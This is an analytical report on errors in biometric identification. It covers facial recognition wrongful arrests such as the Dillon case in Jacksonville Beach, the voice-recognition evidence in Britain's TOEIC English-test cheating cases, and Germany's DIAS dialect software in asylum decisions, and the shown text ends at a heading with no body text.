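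The investigator telephoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon remembers saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He remembers the investigator replying, "I'm convinced it's you." The police file has no record of the call, so Dillon is the only source for this account.

On 10 January 2024, an officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had been busy on the night and had not heard everything the man said, but she knew him as a regular customer. According to the complaint, the police never showed the girl the photographs.

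The file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July the investigator applied for a warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice, and a judge signed it the next day. According to the complaint, the application left out Dillon's denial, the word "regular" and the distance to Fort Myers. It also left out that a search of the county's licence plate readers had found no record of either of Dillon's vehicles in the three days around the incident.

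The licence plate search is fairly weak evidence, since Dillon's car might not have passed a reader, or he could have travelled in someone else's. The manager's remark that the man was a regular is much stronger evidence. If she was right, the man was almost certainly not Dillon, and if she was wrong, her memory was a poor basis for identifying anyone. The warrant included only the part of her evidence that pointed to Dillon.

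Police also had better ways to find the man. He picked up food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through an app, which would normally leave a phone number, email address or payment record. The complaint alleges that police never asked McDonald's for these records or looked for footage of his earlier visits, although a regular customer would probably have appeared in some.

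The sergeant, the investigator, the manager, the prosecutor's office and the judge each had a chance to stop the mistake. But the judge relied on the investigator's summary, and Jacksonville Beach police later said that prosecutors alone decided whether to seek a warrant. Adding another reviewer does little good if they see only the evidence that supports the match.

Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October 2024, 59 days after the arrest. News From The States also reported that the charges were dropped. The warrant and the investigator's notes should show whether the complaint quotes them accurately. Claims about the quality of the search image, any warnings the sergeant gave or failed to give, and whether the investigator deliberately left out evidence are still allegations.

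Dillon sued on 10 June 2026. The original filing, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs a face database used across Florida. The amended complaint of 13 July drops that sheriff and keeps the city, the two officers and Jacksonville's sheriff as defendants. The ACLU's press release, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), had said that the search used the Pinellas system, but in describing the search, the amended complaint refers only to "an FRT database". Both sheriffs' offices have publicly rejected arresting someone on a match alone. Jacksonville's sheriff said he would probably kick someone out of his office for offering him a face match as probable cause, the standard of evidence American police need for an arrest.

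### What the 93% meant

The 93% figure measured the similarity between the two faces, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the footage. To work out that probability, police would have needed to know how often two strangers score 93 or more with pictures this poor, how many faces the software had searched, and how likely the culprit was to be in the database. The Pinellas database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If the search used that database, and strangers scored 93 or more once in every ten million comparisons, it would have returned about four strangers.

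Even if police had been certain who the man in the restaurant was, they would still have needed evidence of what he did there to judge how likely he was to be guilty.

### Why the line-up misled the witness

A photo line-up mixes the suspect's picture with "fillers", pictures of people police know to be innocent. If a mistaken tip-off leads detectives to suspect someone, that person probably looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness has no special reason to pick them.

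A face search removes this protection because it selects people for looking like the culprit. Police then choose lineup fillers who resemble the software's candidate, and the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than the candidate does. An honest witness with a good memory may well pick the candidate for that reason.

The better the software is at finding lookalikes, the less a line-up can add to the evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

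The judge was nevertheless told in the warrant for Dillon that the manager had chosen "the same subject" as the face search, as if two independent sources had agreed. After Detroit's third wrongful arrest became public, the city's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a search to a line-up could "taint" the line-up (Wessler, 2024, *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*).

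### Other arrests

The checks failed in similar ways elsewhere. The details below come from the ACLU's accounts and the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

| Person arrested | Time held | Human check | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, January 2020 | About 30 hours | A witness viewed a line-up | Police built the line-up around the software's candidate |
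| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, February 2023 | 11 hours | A witness viewed a line-up | The same, and police overlooked that she was eight months pregnant and the suspect was not |
| Randal Reid, Georgia, November 2022, on a Louisiana warrant | Nearly a week | Police had agreed to verify any match | They relied on the match alone |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, July 2025, on a North Dakota warrant | Nearly six months | Police could have checked where she was | They apparently never asked whether she could have been in North Dakota |

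The ACLU claims in its complaint that a line-up or other visual identification followed the search in every known case. This seems overstated, because Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, wrote that police in Reid's case relied solely on the search. The cases are more alike in what police did not check. Reid had never been to Louisiana, and a few questions about his whereabouts would have been more useful than another visual identification.

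Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail after being arrested over bank fraud in Maryland. The police did not run the face recognition search that produced her name. According to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, a bank's investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told the first police force that the name came from such software, but told two others only that the suspect had been "recognized", so officers in those two forces had no obvious reason to treat the name with caution.

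Robert Williams's suit against Detroit ended in a settlement that changed police rules. Woodruff and Reid have also sued over their arrests. In 2026, the ACLU wrote to three Maryland police departments on behalf of Kimberlee Williams, asking for accountability and policy changes.

### How many cases there are

Published counts of wrongful arrests differ mostly because they were made at different times. Wessler counted at least seven in April 2024. Yu and Wessler listed 14 people two years later, and the ACLU's figure reached 15 in June 2026, after reports that Jacksonville's sheriff's office had arrested Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail. CBS News wrote of "more than a dozen". The Federation of American Scientists' count of "at least nine" as of March 2026 was already out of date, because at least ten cases were public before that month, according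 to the dates in the ACLU's complaint.

The count of 15 wrongful arrests is too low if the Legal Aid Society, which defends people in New York who cannot afford a lawyer, is right. It says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, but the ACLU's list has only one from New York City. The list also leaves out disputed cases, such as that of Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015 and who maintains that the match was false.

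Cases also take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail, or never learns that software suggested their name, may not appear in any count of these cases.

The known cases are good evidence of how the checks fail, but none of these totals gives an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many people police arrested after a search and how many of them were innocent. Dividing Legal Aid's seven cases by the 2,878 arrests that New York police attributed to face recognition in their first five years of using it gives about 0.2%, but that figure is unreliable because the two numbers cover different periods and the seven are only the cases that one organisation noticed.

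### Why most of those arrested were Black

CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, has confirmed at least seven misidentifications, six of them involving Black people. Yu and Wessler say only that "most" of the 14 people on the longer list were Black. That means at least eight, and at most 12 because Lipps and Kimberlee Williams are white. Black people therefore make up between 57% and 86% of the list, compared with about 14% of the US population.

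Algorithms account for some of this. In 2019 NIST published tests of 189 algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In one-to-many searches, which are closer to what detectives do, Black women had higher false positive rates, though not with every algorithm.

Those algorithms are now old, and the software has improved. The Federation of American Scientists reports that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations but differences between groups remain. In the NIST results described earlier, a 2023 algorithm still falsely matched one group more than 200 times as often as another.

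Such ratios are weak evidence about face matches in Detroit or New York because they compare old women from one region with younger men from another, whereas most of the people on the ACLU's list are men. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that Black Americans may differ in appearance from people in East Africa, so results for African nationalities may not apply to them. The most relevant gap for these arrests is between Black and white American men, and it is probably much smaller than the headline figures.

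The choice of whom to search for also matters, as it does in Britain. Amnesty International's *USA* (2025), based on thousands of New York police records obtained through a lawsuit, describes extensive surveillance of protesters and communities of colour, including frequent use of face recognition. Amnesty campaigns against the technology, and the records do not give the race of everyone searched for.

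Apparently only three of the 15 people arrested are women, although tests by NIST and in Britain found more false positives for women. If arrests depended only on algorithm errors, women should make up more than half of the list. The likely reason they don't is that police mostly look for men, and this outweighs the software's bias. Something similar could be true of race, although this rough comparison doesn't prove it.

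The database is a third influence. New York police normally search arrest and parole photographs, according to the department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). Black Americans are overrepresented in such collections because police arrest them at higher rates. Florida's system also includes driving licence photographs, and Clearview AI searches billions of pictures from the internet, so almost anyone can turn up as a candidate. Wider databases might help explain why more of the recent cases involve white people, but the evidence is thin. Even in Dillon's case, the investigator said he was looking at a mugshot, according to Dillon.

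Three of the first seven cases came from Detroit, where roughly three-quarters of residents are Black, so most victims there would probably be Black under any of these explanations. Seven is also a very small sample. If each victim had an even chance of being Black, six or more of the seven would still be Black one time in sixteen.

All of these causes probably contribute, but a list of 15 names does not show how much each one does. A police department could find out by recording the race of the people in its search images, of the candidates returned and of those arrested.

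### Rite Aid's shop bans

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. When the system flagged customers, staff confronted them and sometimes made them leave. After one false match, staff searched an 11-year-old girl.

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FTC found that false positive rates were higher in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and that Rite Aid did not have adequate safeguards in place before it started using the system. Rite Aid had installed the system mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations.

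These two effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an innocent customer is three times as likely to enter a shop with cameras in one area as in another, and that the cameras there are twice as likely to flag them wrongly. Their risk of being wrongly flagged is then six times as high. A more accurate algorithm would reduce the wrong flags per visit but not the difference in exposure to cameras, because Rite Aid's managers chose where to put them.

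Human review was weaker in shops than in police investigations. A shop assistant had to decide on the spot, with little training and often a poor photograph to compare with the customer. No prosecutor or judge reviewed the case afterwards, and a customer who was thrown out had no charge to contest. The harm was usually smaller than a night in jail, but much less likely to be recorded.

### The police case and Detroit's limits

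Police value face searches because they can supply a name when there is only a picture. Before the search that led to Dillon, the investigator had looked through booking photographs and the county's sex offender register and found no match. Without a new lead, cases like this often stall, leaving an offender who approaches children free.

Among the benefits, the Federation of American Scientists reports New York's 2,878 arrests and 68 trafficking suspects whom the FBI and a national child-protection centre identified or arrested in 2023. Arrests are not convictions, and police might have found some of these people anyway, but it seems unlikely that most of the leads were worthless.

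The argument holds only if police treat a match as no more than a lead. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a result "a strong clue, and nothing more". Robert Boyce, a former chief of detectives in New York, told Good Morning America that nobody there could run a search without a case number and a supervisor's approval. Wessler replies that almost every department has such warnings and that they have not worked. Detroit adopted one, written partly in capital letters, in September 2019, and its officers arrested Robert Williams four months later.

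In Detroit, the settlement of Williams's lawsuit replaced that general advice with a rule that officers may not ask for an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar rule into state law. Either rule would have blocked the warrant for Dillon, which was based only on those two pieces of evidence.

This looks like a good rule. It addresses the failure behind more than half of the known cases and still lets police search for a name. But officers might satisfy it with a trivial extra fact, such as the suspect owning a black jacket. A stronger version would also require police to look for evidence that could clear the person and to give the judge whatever they found. The ACLU wants outright bans, which more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have adopted. A ban would prevent these arrests more reliably, but police would also lose every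 useful lead from face searches.

### The New York audit

New York's police department says it never arrests anyone on a face match alone, according to Amsterdam News (2025). It had more than a match when it arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over an act of public lewdness in Manhattan, because a witness had also picked him from a photo line-up. Williams was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. He spent two days in custody, and his lawyer said prosecutors continued the case even after hearing of evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene.

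The Legal Aid Society (2025) also wrote in a letter that one police unit had searched for the suspect and found no match before another unit produced one. Each new search is another chance to find a lookalike, though a second search can be reasonable if the first was done badly. A witness who sees only the final candidate cannot know that an earlier search found no match.

Legal Aid also complained that detectives had bypassed their department's policy, which forbids comparing a suspect's image with pictures outside the police collection unless a senior chief approves it in a specific case. Amsterdam News reported that detectives used a fire marshal's access to Clearview AI to identify a pro-Palestinian protester at Columbia University.

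The city's Department of Investigation, which oversees the police through an inspector general, published its audit on 17 November 2026. The Chief reports that the police largely complied with the city's surveillance disclosure law, but that the auditors found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. CaraComp, citing the news site Patch, reports that the police Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025, and that about a third, or more than 8,000, had no supervisor's review. CaraComp's headline wrongly calls all 26,000 "unchecked".

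Investigators had also searched with public photographs of celebrities in place of the suspect's own picture, against department policy, presumably because that picture was too poor. The software then returns people who look like the celebrity, and even someone with a high similarity score may not look much like the suspect.

The audit's figures, which cover one division, show that thousands of searches a year lacked the supervision Boyce described. The audit does not show that any of these searches led to a wrongful arrest. The auditors made 17 recommendations, and the police department said it was reviewing the report.

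## Voice recognition and the British English-test cheating cases

From 2014, Britain's Home Office cancelled the visas of thousands of people because voice recognition software, checked by human listeners, indicated that someone else had taken their English test. Most of them probably had cheated, but judges, auditors and experts argued for a decade over how many were innocent. Their estimates range from a few hundred or fewer to about 2,000. Police who follow up a false face match, by contrast, can usually establish that they have the wrong person.

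### How software compares two voices

Speaker recognition works much like face recognition. A program called an encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and two recordings match if their lists are similar enough. The numbers partly reflect the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth, which differ from person to person, but they also change with the speaker's mood and the quality of the recording. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 encoders and found that their average error rose from 8% to 26% when one recording was neutral and the other fearful.

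That figure is an equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where the system falsely matches two different people as often as it fails to match two recordings of the same person. Researchers quote it because it summarizes a system's accuracy in one number, but an agency that wanted to avoid false accusations would set a higher threshold.

The testing company in the British cases looked for one voice under several names, reasoning that a professional stand-in would sit the test for many people. This resembles a one-to-many search. If the software compared each of about 58,000 recordings with all the others and falsely matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, an honest candidate would have about a 6% chance of at least one false match. The risk would be much lower if it compared only recordings from the same test centre.

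### How ETS checked the tests

The Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC) was one of several English tests the Home Office accepted for student and other visa applications. Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit company, set the test, and private centres in Britain ran it. In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama broadcast secret footage from two centres in which better English speakers took the test in place of the candidates. A court later heard that the stand-ins earned £50 a test and that candidates paid £500 for a guaranteed pass.

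ETS then checked the recordings of every TOEIC speaking test since 2011. In May 2014 it was still presenting its voice software as a new, patent-pending security measure, according to The PIE News' *ETS reveals fallout in UK contained; unveils voice biometrics* (2014). The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found in its *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) that ETS had never used the technology on TOEIC before and ran no pilot or control group.

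The software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests worldwide, or 88%. Two trained listeners in the United States then checked each match independently. They upheld 58% of the matches and had at least some doubt about the other 42%, so they clearly did not just approve whatever the software flagged. The work was still demanding. ETS began with 19 experienced assessors and added about 70 staff, who attended a training event and were paired with an experienced "buddy". If all the listeners shared the matches equally, each made about 1,300 judgements.

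ETS next looked at the pattern of results at each centre and reclassified some tests. Of 58,459 tests taken in Britain, it ended up with these categories:

| ETS's category | UK tests | Share | Meaning | Home Office response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 | 58% | The same voice appeared under more than one name | Cancelled the visa if it could identify the person |
| Questionable | 22,476 | 39% | Something else about the test was suspicious | Asked for a new test and an interview before extending the visa |
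| Released | 2,222 | 4% | ETS accepted the result | None |

A result could be "questionable" simply because the candidate had used a centre where many other results were invalid, even if the listeners had not confirmed a matched voice. In some of these tests, the software had presumably found a match that the listeners then doubted, but ETS did not clear a candidate just because the listeners rejected the match. The often-quoted figure of 97% combines the "invalid" and "questionable" results, so it reflects how little ETS trusted its British centres and does not show how many people the voice checks caught.

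In principle, a test became invalid only if the software and both listeners agreed. But ETS's lists contain 462 more invalid tests than the listeners had confirmed, probably because ETS reclassified tests by centre. The Home Office could not tell the auditors how many tests ETS had moved between categories.

### What happened to the people flagged

Five civil servants visited ETS in June 2014 and listened to a few recordings. None had expertise in voice recognition, and the Home Office sought no expert opinion on the checks for two years. Meanwhile, it wrote to people with invalid results, telling them that their visas had ended and they had to leave the country immediately.

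By the end of March 2019 the Home Office had forcibly removed about 2,500 people who had taken the test, and border officers had refused entry to almost 400. Another 7,200 had left voluntarily. Some of them may have left for unrelated reasons, but the National Audit Office also warned that the totals may be too low. People with questionable results were supposed to be treated less harshly. Caroline Nokes, then a Home Office minister, told Parliament that none of them lost the right to stay because of the result without first having the chance to take another test (Nokes (2018), in *Educational Testing Service*).

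Tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals by then. The people accused won about 40% of the first-level appeals that were decided for either side. This is not an error rate, because most of them appealed on human rights grounds and could win for reasons such as having a British child. The Home Office analysed why it lost only in its first 385 defeats, up to September 2016. In 17% of these, or about 65 cases, the appellant had proved their innocence, and in a further 57% the Home Office had failed to prove cheating. So at least dozens of the people accused were innocent, counting only those who had the means to appeal.

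Many others had little chance to do so, because a change in the law limited appeals and some people could appeal only after leaving Britain. In December 2017 the courts ruled that appeals from abroad did not protect human rights adequately. The ruling came too late for people who had already gone home and given up.

### How many matches were wrong

The best-known expert estimates are 20% and 30% on one side and 1% on the other, but these are percentages of different things, and the gap between them is smaller than it looks.

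In 2015 an expert for the National Union of Students (NUS) suggested that the software could have misclassified between 1% and 20% of recordings, and that human checks typically have an error rate of up to 30%. A false accusation normally required both the software and the human check to be wrong, so the expert's upper estimate was about 2,000 people, roughly 20% of 30% of the invalid results. This estimate counts the two listeners as a single check. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would drop to about 600, but they heard the same recordings, and two voices similar enough to fool one listener would often fool the other.

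In a 2016 report, the Home Office's expert assumed that the 2% error rate from a pilot on another ETS test, the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), also applied to TOEIC. Because the listeners had then rejected 42% of the matches, he concluded that far less than 1% of the people with invalid results were innocent.

The listeners' 42% rejection rate is hard to reconcile with this argument. If only two in every hundred software matches were wrong and the listeners rejected 42, they must have rejected at least 40 correct ones. They may have been that cautious, and the expert thought that many cheats had received the benefit of the doubt. Or the software may have been wrong far more than 2% of the time. Accuracy would then have depended much more on the listeners, and nobody outside ETS knew how good they were. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used, and neither had heard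 many of the recordings. The NUS expert said half of the few he heard were below the minimum quality for voice recognition.

By the time of the Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022), the leading judgment on this evidence, the two voice experts' estimates of the error rate were much closer. The tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, recorded estimates of 1% from Dr Harrison and perhaps 3% from Dr French. *TOEIC Common Documents*, a collection from Bindmans, the law firm that represented many students, identifies Harrison as the expert who reported for the NUS. Yet the judges attribute to him much the same reasoning from a pilot that the auditors attribute to the Home Office's expert. Either Harrison changed his mind or the judges mixed up the two men. This discrepancy did not affect the outcome, because the judges accepted that the rate could be as high as 3%.

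The judges described the 1% as the error rate "not of the entire process, but of this final part of ...". That leaves some room for interpretation:

| What the percentage applies to | Number of tests | Wrong at 1% | Wrong at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK tests classed as invalid | 33,663 | 337 | 1,010 |
| Software matches sent to the listeners, including some from abroad | 58,464 | 585 | 1,754 |
| UK tests that candidates took honestly | About 25,000 at most | About 250 | About 750 |

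The Home Office's figure of fewer than 350 cases uses the first reading, which is what an accused person would want to know. The judges' wording fits the second reading at least as well as the first. The third is the false positive rate in the strict sense. All of these are counts of tests, and the number of people would be slightly lower because some candidates took more than one.

The tests taken abroad provide a rough check on these estimates. ETS checked 8,013 of them and classed 534 as invalid. Even if all 8,013 candidates had been honest, the false positive rate would have been 7%, and some of them surely cheated. The same rate among honest candidates in Britain would mean about 1,800 false accusations. The true number could be higher if the British recordings were worse or the software had more recordings to compare them with, but it would be surprising if it were many times higher.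 Even a pessimist should therefore accept that more than nine in ten of the invalid results contained a repeated voice.

About 92% of the invalid tests had scores that indicated a fluent speaker, compared with 28% of the tests ETS cleared. One would expect this if paid stand-ins had taken most of the invalid tests. But there were two anomalies. A hundred invalid tests had speaking scores below the level required for study in Britain, which is unexpected if paid stand-ins took them. ETS also cleared only 93 people with the very highest speaking scores, though a similar test from another company had a cluster of candidates at the top. ETS may therefore have classed some excellent speakers' honest tests as invalid or questionable. The Home Office had not investigated either anomaly.

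### Accent

Two strangers who grew up speaking the same language share habits of rhythm and pronunciation, which could make their voices harder to tell apart when they speak English. According to Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, speech carries a person's identity and accent in the same signal, so a system cannot simply strip out the accent. Candidates in the reported TOEIC cases came from countries including India, Pakistan and Nepal, and the listeners worked in the United States.

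Nobody measured how often the software or the listeners confused strangers with similar accents. Without a control group of honest TOEIC candidates, ETS could not calculate an error rate for Hindi speakers or anyone else. According to the auditors and the tribunal, the experts' arguments were about sound quality, the listeners' training and the amount of speech available. Accent matters to those arguments because the 2% starting figure came from a TOEFL pilot. If the people in that pilot had a wider mix of accents than the candidates at British test centres, the pilot would have made telling voices apart look easier than it was.

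Recent research suggests that voice recognition may be less accurate on accented English, but does not settle the question. Kamel and colleagues found an average equal error rate of about 11% on English recordings labelled "native" and 18% on accented English. The rate for Hindi-accented speech was also 18%. But they warn that comparing the native and accented sets cannot isolate the effect of accent, because the recordings came from different collections. The "native" label is itself doubtful, since it means only that the recordings came from the English section of a public collection. The averages also include five encoders not trained to recognise speakers, which had error rates of 33% to 42% across the whole benchmark. The seven trained for this task had rates of 10% to 18%, so a purpose-built system should have lower error rates than these averages.

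In tests that combined the two collections, the average error was only about 8%. This may be because strangers with similar accents are harder to separate than strangers with different ones, but the result would fit equally well if the encoders were picking up differences between the microphones.

*FROST-EMA* (2025), a study of Finnish and Russian speech, is better controlled because it recorded speakers in both their first and second languages. Women's equal error rate fell from 5.2% in their first language to 3.3% in their second, while men's rose from 3.3% to 4.3%. Speaking a second language therefore did not consistently raise error rates, but the study does not test whether voice recognition mistakes people with the same accent for one another.

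Accent also affects human listeners. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), a study of synthetic and real speech, found that people rated speaker similarity higher when the speaker shared their accent. If that carried over to ETS, American listeners would have been slightly less likely to judge that two Indian voices belonged to the same person, which would have protected candidates. But it would be unwise to rely on this, because rating similarity on a scale is a different task from deciding whether two unfamiliar voices belong to the same person.

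Comparing the recording with a fresh sample of the candidate's speech would have cleared up many doubts about accent. If the voices matched, ETS had confused two people. ETS did not release recordings at first. When some students eventually obtained theirs, they found that the voice belonged to someone else. Accent could not explain that, and the dispute became how another person's voice had been filed under their name.

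### Whose recording it was

A correct voice match can still implicate an innocent candidate if the recording is linked to the wrong person. None of the error rates above includes this kind of mistake.

In written evidence that Bindmans reproduces, Peter Sommer, a professor of digital evidence who appeared for some of the accused, described the weaknesses. ETS had designed its security to catch candidates who cheated on their own, and it let the centres' staff enter candidates' details. The voice files he saw did not include passport numbers, so nobody could use the numbers to check whose files they were. Sommer and two other computer experts, one of them commissioned by the Home Office, agreed that the controls were inadequate and that a single session could mix honest candidates with people who had paid for a pass. By then the centres' computers were no longer available for inspection.

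This could put an absurd burden on individuals. One student told the auditors that he had taken his test in London, but the Home Office stated in its letter that he was in Leicester that day. He had bank records showing he was in London. Officials replied that this did not prove his innocence, because he could have sent someone else to take the test.

The courts became less receptive to challenges to the evidence over time. In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal found that the Home Office's general evidence had "multiple frailties". The evidence was enough to require an answer from the two students, but once they had given one, the Home Office failed to prove that they had been dishonest. The following year, in *Mohd Nawaz, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State*, a judge held that candidates could not object to the listeners' lack of visible notes if they had been offered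 a copy of the recording. That is reasonable where the question is whose voice is on the recording, but it means that nobody can now check how the listeners reached their decisions.

In 2022 the Upper Tribunal went further, holding that the evidence was "amply sufficient" to prove cheating on the balance of probabilities unless credible evidence contradicted it, and that the process was "not shown to have been generally inaccurate". The two appellants, known as DK and RK, had obtained their recordings, and neither recognised the voice as their own. The judges had other reasons to disbelieve them. RK's first score had been too low for her visa, and the Home Office later received a better one from a test she said she had never taken.

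The judges reasoned that recordings were unlikely to be mislabelled, because a centre selling passes would take care to credit them to the customers who had paid. Sommer had shown where errors could occur but had not found one, and he thought accidental errors very unlikely. The judges also relied on ETS's worldwide reputation. That seems a weaker argument, because criminals did not generally run ETS's other tests, and ETS had earlier assured the Home Office that suspiciously high scores at its British centres were genuine. The auditors also found about 6,000 people wrongly listed as UK nationals in ETS's data, which neither they nor the Home Office could explain.

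Much of the judgment rests on the base rate. The judges held that, since thousands of people had certainly cheated, it was not inherently unlikely that a given appellant had. At one centre whose managers were convicted, the staff's own spreadsheet listed a likely stand-in for 145 of 795 tests, or 18%. If the voice checks caught 80% of stand-ins and wrongly flagged 1% of honest candidates, a flag at that centre would be right about 95% of the time. At a centre where only 1% of candidates had cheated, it would be right about 45% of the time. The judges' argument is strong where there is film, a spreadsheet or a confession, but it becomes circular where the main evidence that a centre was corrupt is the number of voice matches there.

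Even at a corrupt centre, a candidate might not have wanted a stand-in. Bernita Basnet, who gave evidence at one of the criminal trials, spoke good English and had come to take the test herself, but a woman sat down beside her and insisted on taking it for her. The judges in 2022 thought it highly unlikely that a candidate in such a session would not have known what was going on. Basnet knew and protested, but a voice check could not have distinguished her from a willing customer.

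Later evidence made it easier to see how a centre might cheat without a candidate knowing. The BBC's *The English test that ruined thousands of lives* (2022) reported whistleblower testimony and official documents that raised new doubts about the case against the accused. In *Varkey & Joseph* (2024), the Upper Tribunal accepted that some centres had used hidden rooms. In one possible method, honest candidates take the test in the open room while stand-ins take it in another, and the centre uploads only the stand-ins' answers. Everyone passes, and an honest candidate who has paid the ordinary fee notices nothing. This supplies a motive for using stand-ins for honest candidates, which the judges in 2022 could not see. The Upper Tribunal nevertheless held that cruder methods, with the candidates' collusion, were widespread, and that showing the hidden-room method was possible did not make it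 probable. A voice match therefore remains strong evidence that calls for a credible explanation.

The National Audit Office concluded in 2019 that there had been large-scale cheating, but that some people may have been wrongly accused and unfairly removed. This is compatible with the tribunal's conclusion. A tribunal decides whether one person probably cheated, and evidence that is right 94% of the time easily meets that standard if nothing contradicts it. Across 33,663 invalid results, the same evidence would be wrong about 2,000 times. The tribunal's approach protects those people only if they get a hearing and can offer more than a denial, and the Home Office had removed many people before any hearing. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said the Home Office should have been as vigorous in protecting the innocent as in pursuing cheats, however few the innocent were.

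Redress has mostly come case by case. By March 2019, 4,157 people with invalid results had gained permission to stay in Britain, and 477 of them had become citizens, though the Home Office had not tracked why. It settled its claim against ETS's European subsidiary for £1.6 million in 2018, after spending an estimated £21 million on the affair. In the 2024 case, the Home Office had agreed to withdraw its refusals and give Varkey, a nurse with a degree in English literature, at least 60 days to apply again if he could clear his name. The tribunal heard his case in December 2023, eleven and a half years after the disputed test.

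## Dialect recognition in German asylum cases

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses software called DIAS to estimate which dialect an asylum seeker speaks. DIAS compares a recording of the applicant with the speech typical of a region. If the result does not fit the country the applicant claims to come from, an official asks about it at the asylum interview. BAMF says DIAS recognises about 85% of Arabic dialects correctly, but nobody has published how often it contradicts applicants who are telling the truth.

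### From a phone call to a percentage

About half of the people who sought asylum in Germany in 2024 had no recognised identity papers, according to Left party MPs whose question appears in the federal government's answer, *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026). Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* links the introduction of DIAS in 2017 partly to the scandal of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who deceived officials into granting him protection by posing as a Syrian.

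Staff use DIAS on applicants over 14 whose documents are missing or look forged, according to Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). An official enters the file number, and the system rings an office telephone. The applicant answers and describes a picture in their mother tongue for two to three minutes. The official then checks that there is enough speech and not too much noise, and can repeat the recording if necessary. The system sends a report to the applicant's file.

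A typical DIAS result might be 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. The software also covers Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, and Dari and Farsi, the forms of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran. It compares pronunciation, the frequency of different speech sounds, and syntax with models built from earlier recordings. Nicolas Chevreux, an adviser whose clients are mostly Afghans, told Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, that Vietnamese sometimes turned up in the reports. This may be because DIAS also has background models for 19 other languages, including Vietnamese.

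According to official figures, staff used the dialect recognition software 9,923 times in 2020, 15,052 times in 2021 and 29,632 times in 2022. *Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026) reports 22,947 uses in the first half of 2023 but only 2,431 in the first half of 2024. First-time asylum applications fell by only 30% in 2024, so most of that drop must have another cause, such as a change in when staff use the software or how they count its use.

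### Why dialect is weak evidence of nationality

A person's speech reflects where they grew up and whom they talked to, and it often does not correspond to their nationality, which is a legal status. Levantine Arabic, for example, is the everyday language of Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. An official told a researcher that people on both sides of the Jordanian border near the Syrian city of Daraa speak the same dialect. Even if DIAS identified that dialect perfectly, it could not distinguish a Syrian from a Jordanian.

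The opposite mistake is also possible. An Afghan who grew up as a refugee in Iran may speak like an Iranian, so correctly identifying her dialect would cast doubt on her true statement that she is Afghan. That doubt could affect her asylum claim, because Germany gave protection to 67% of Afghan applicants in 2025 but only 23% of Iranian applicants.

Other applicants speak a minority dialect, mix several varieties, or have picked up new speech habits over years of migration. The office replies that it uses DIAS only for people who speak one of the dialects the software covers. But Verfassungsblog points out that officials use the software because they do not know where the person comes from, so they cannot reliably exclude the people for whom it works poorly.

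Mark Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplied most of the training recordings. He told Mrkaja that he would want a well-documented quantitative evaluation before believing that a system could sort people into precisely defined dialects. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, he called sharply distinguishing spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless", but said he was no expert on Persian languages. The BAMF introduced a Pashto model in July 2022 and stopped using it in April 2023.

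### What the 85% means

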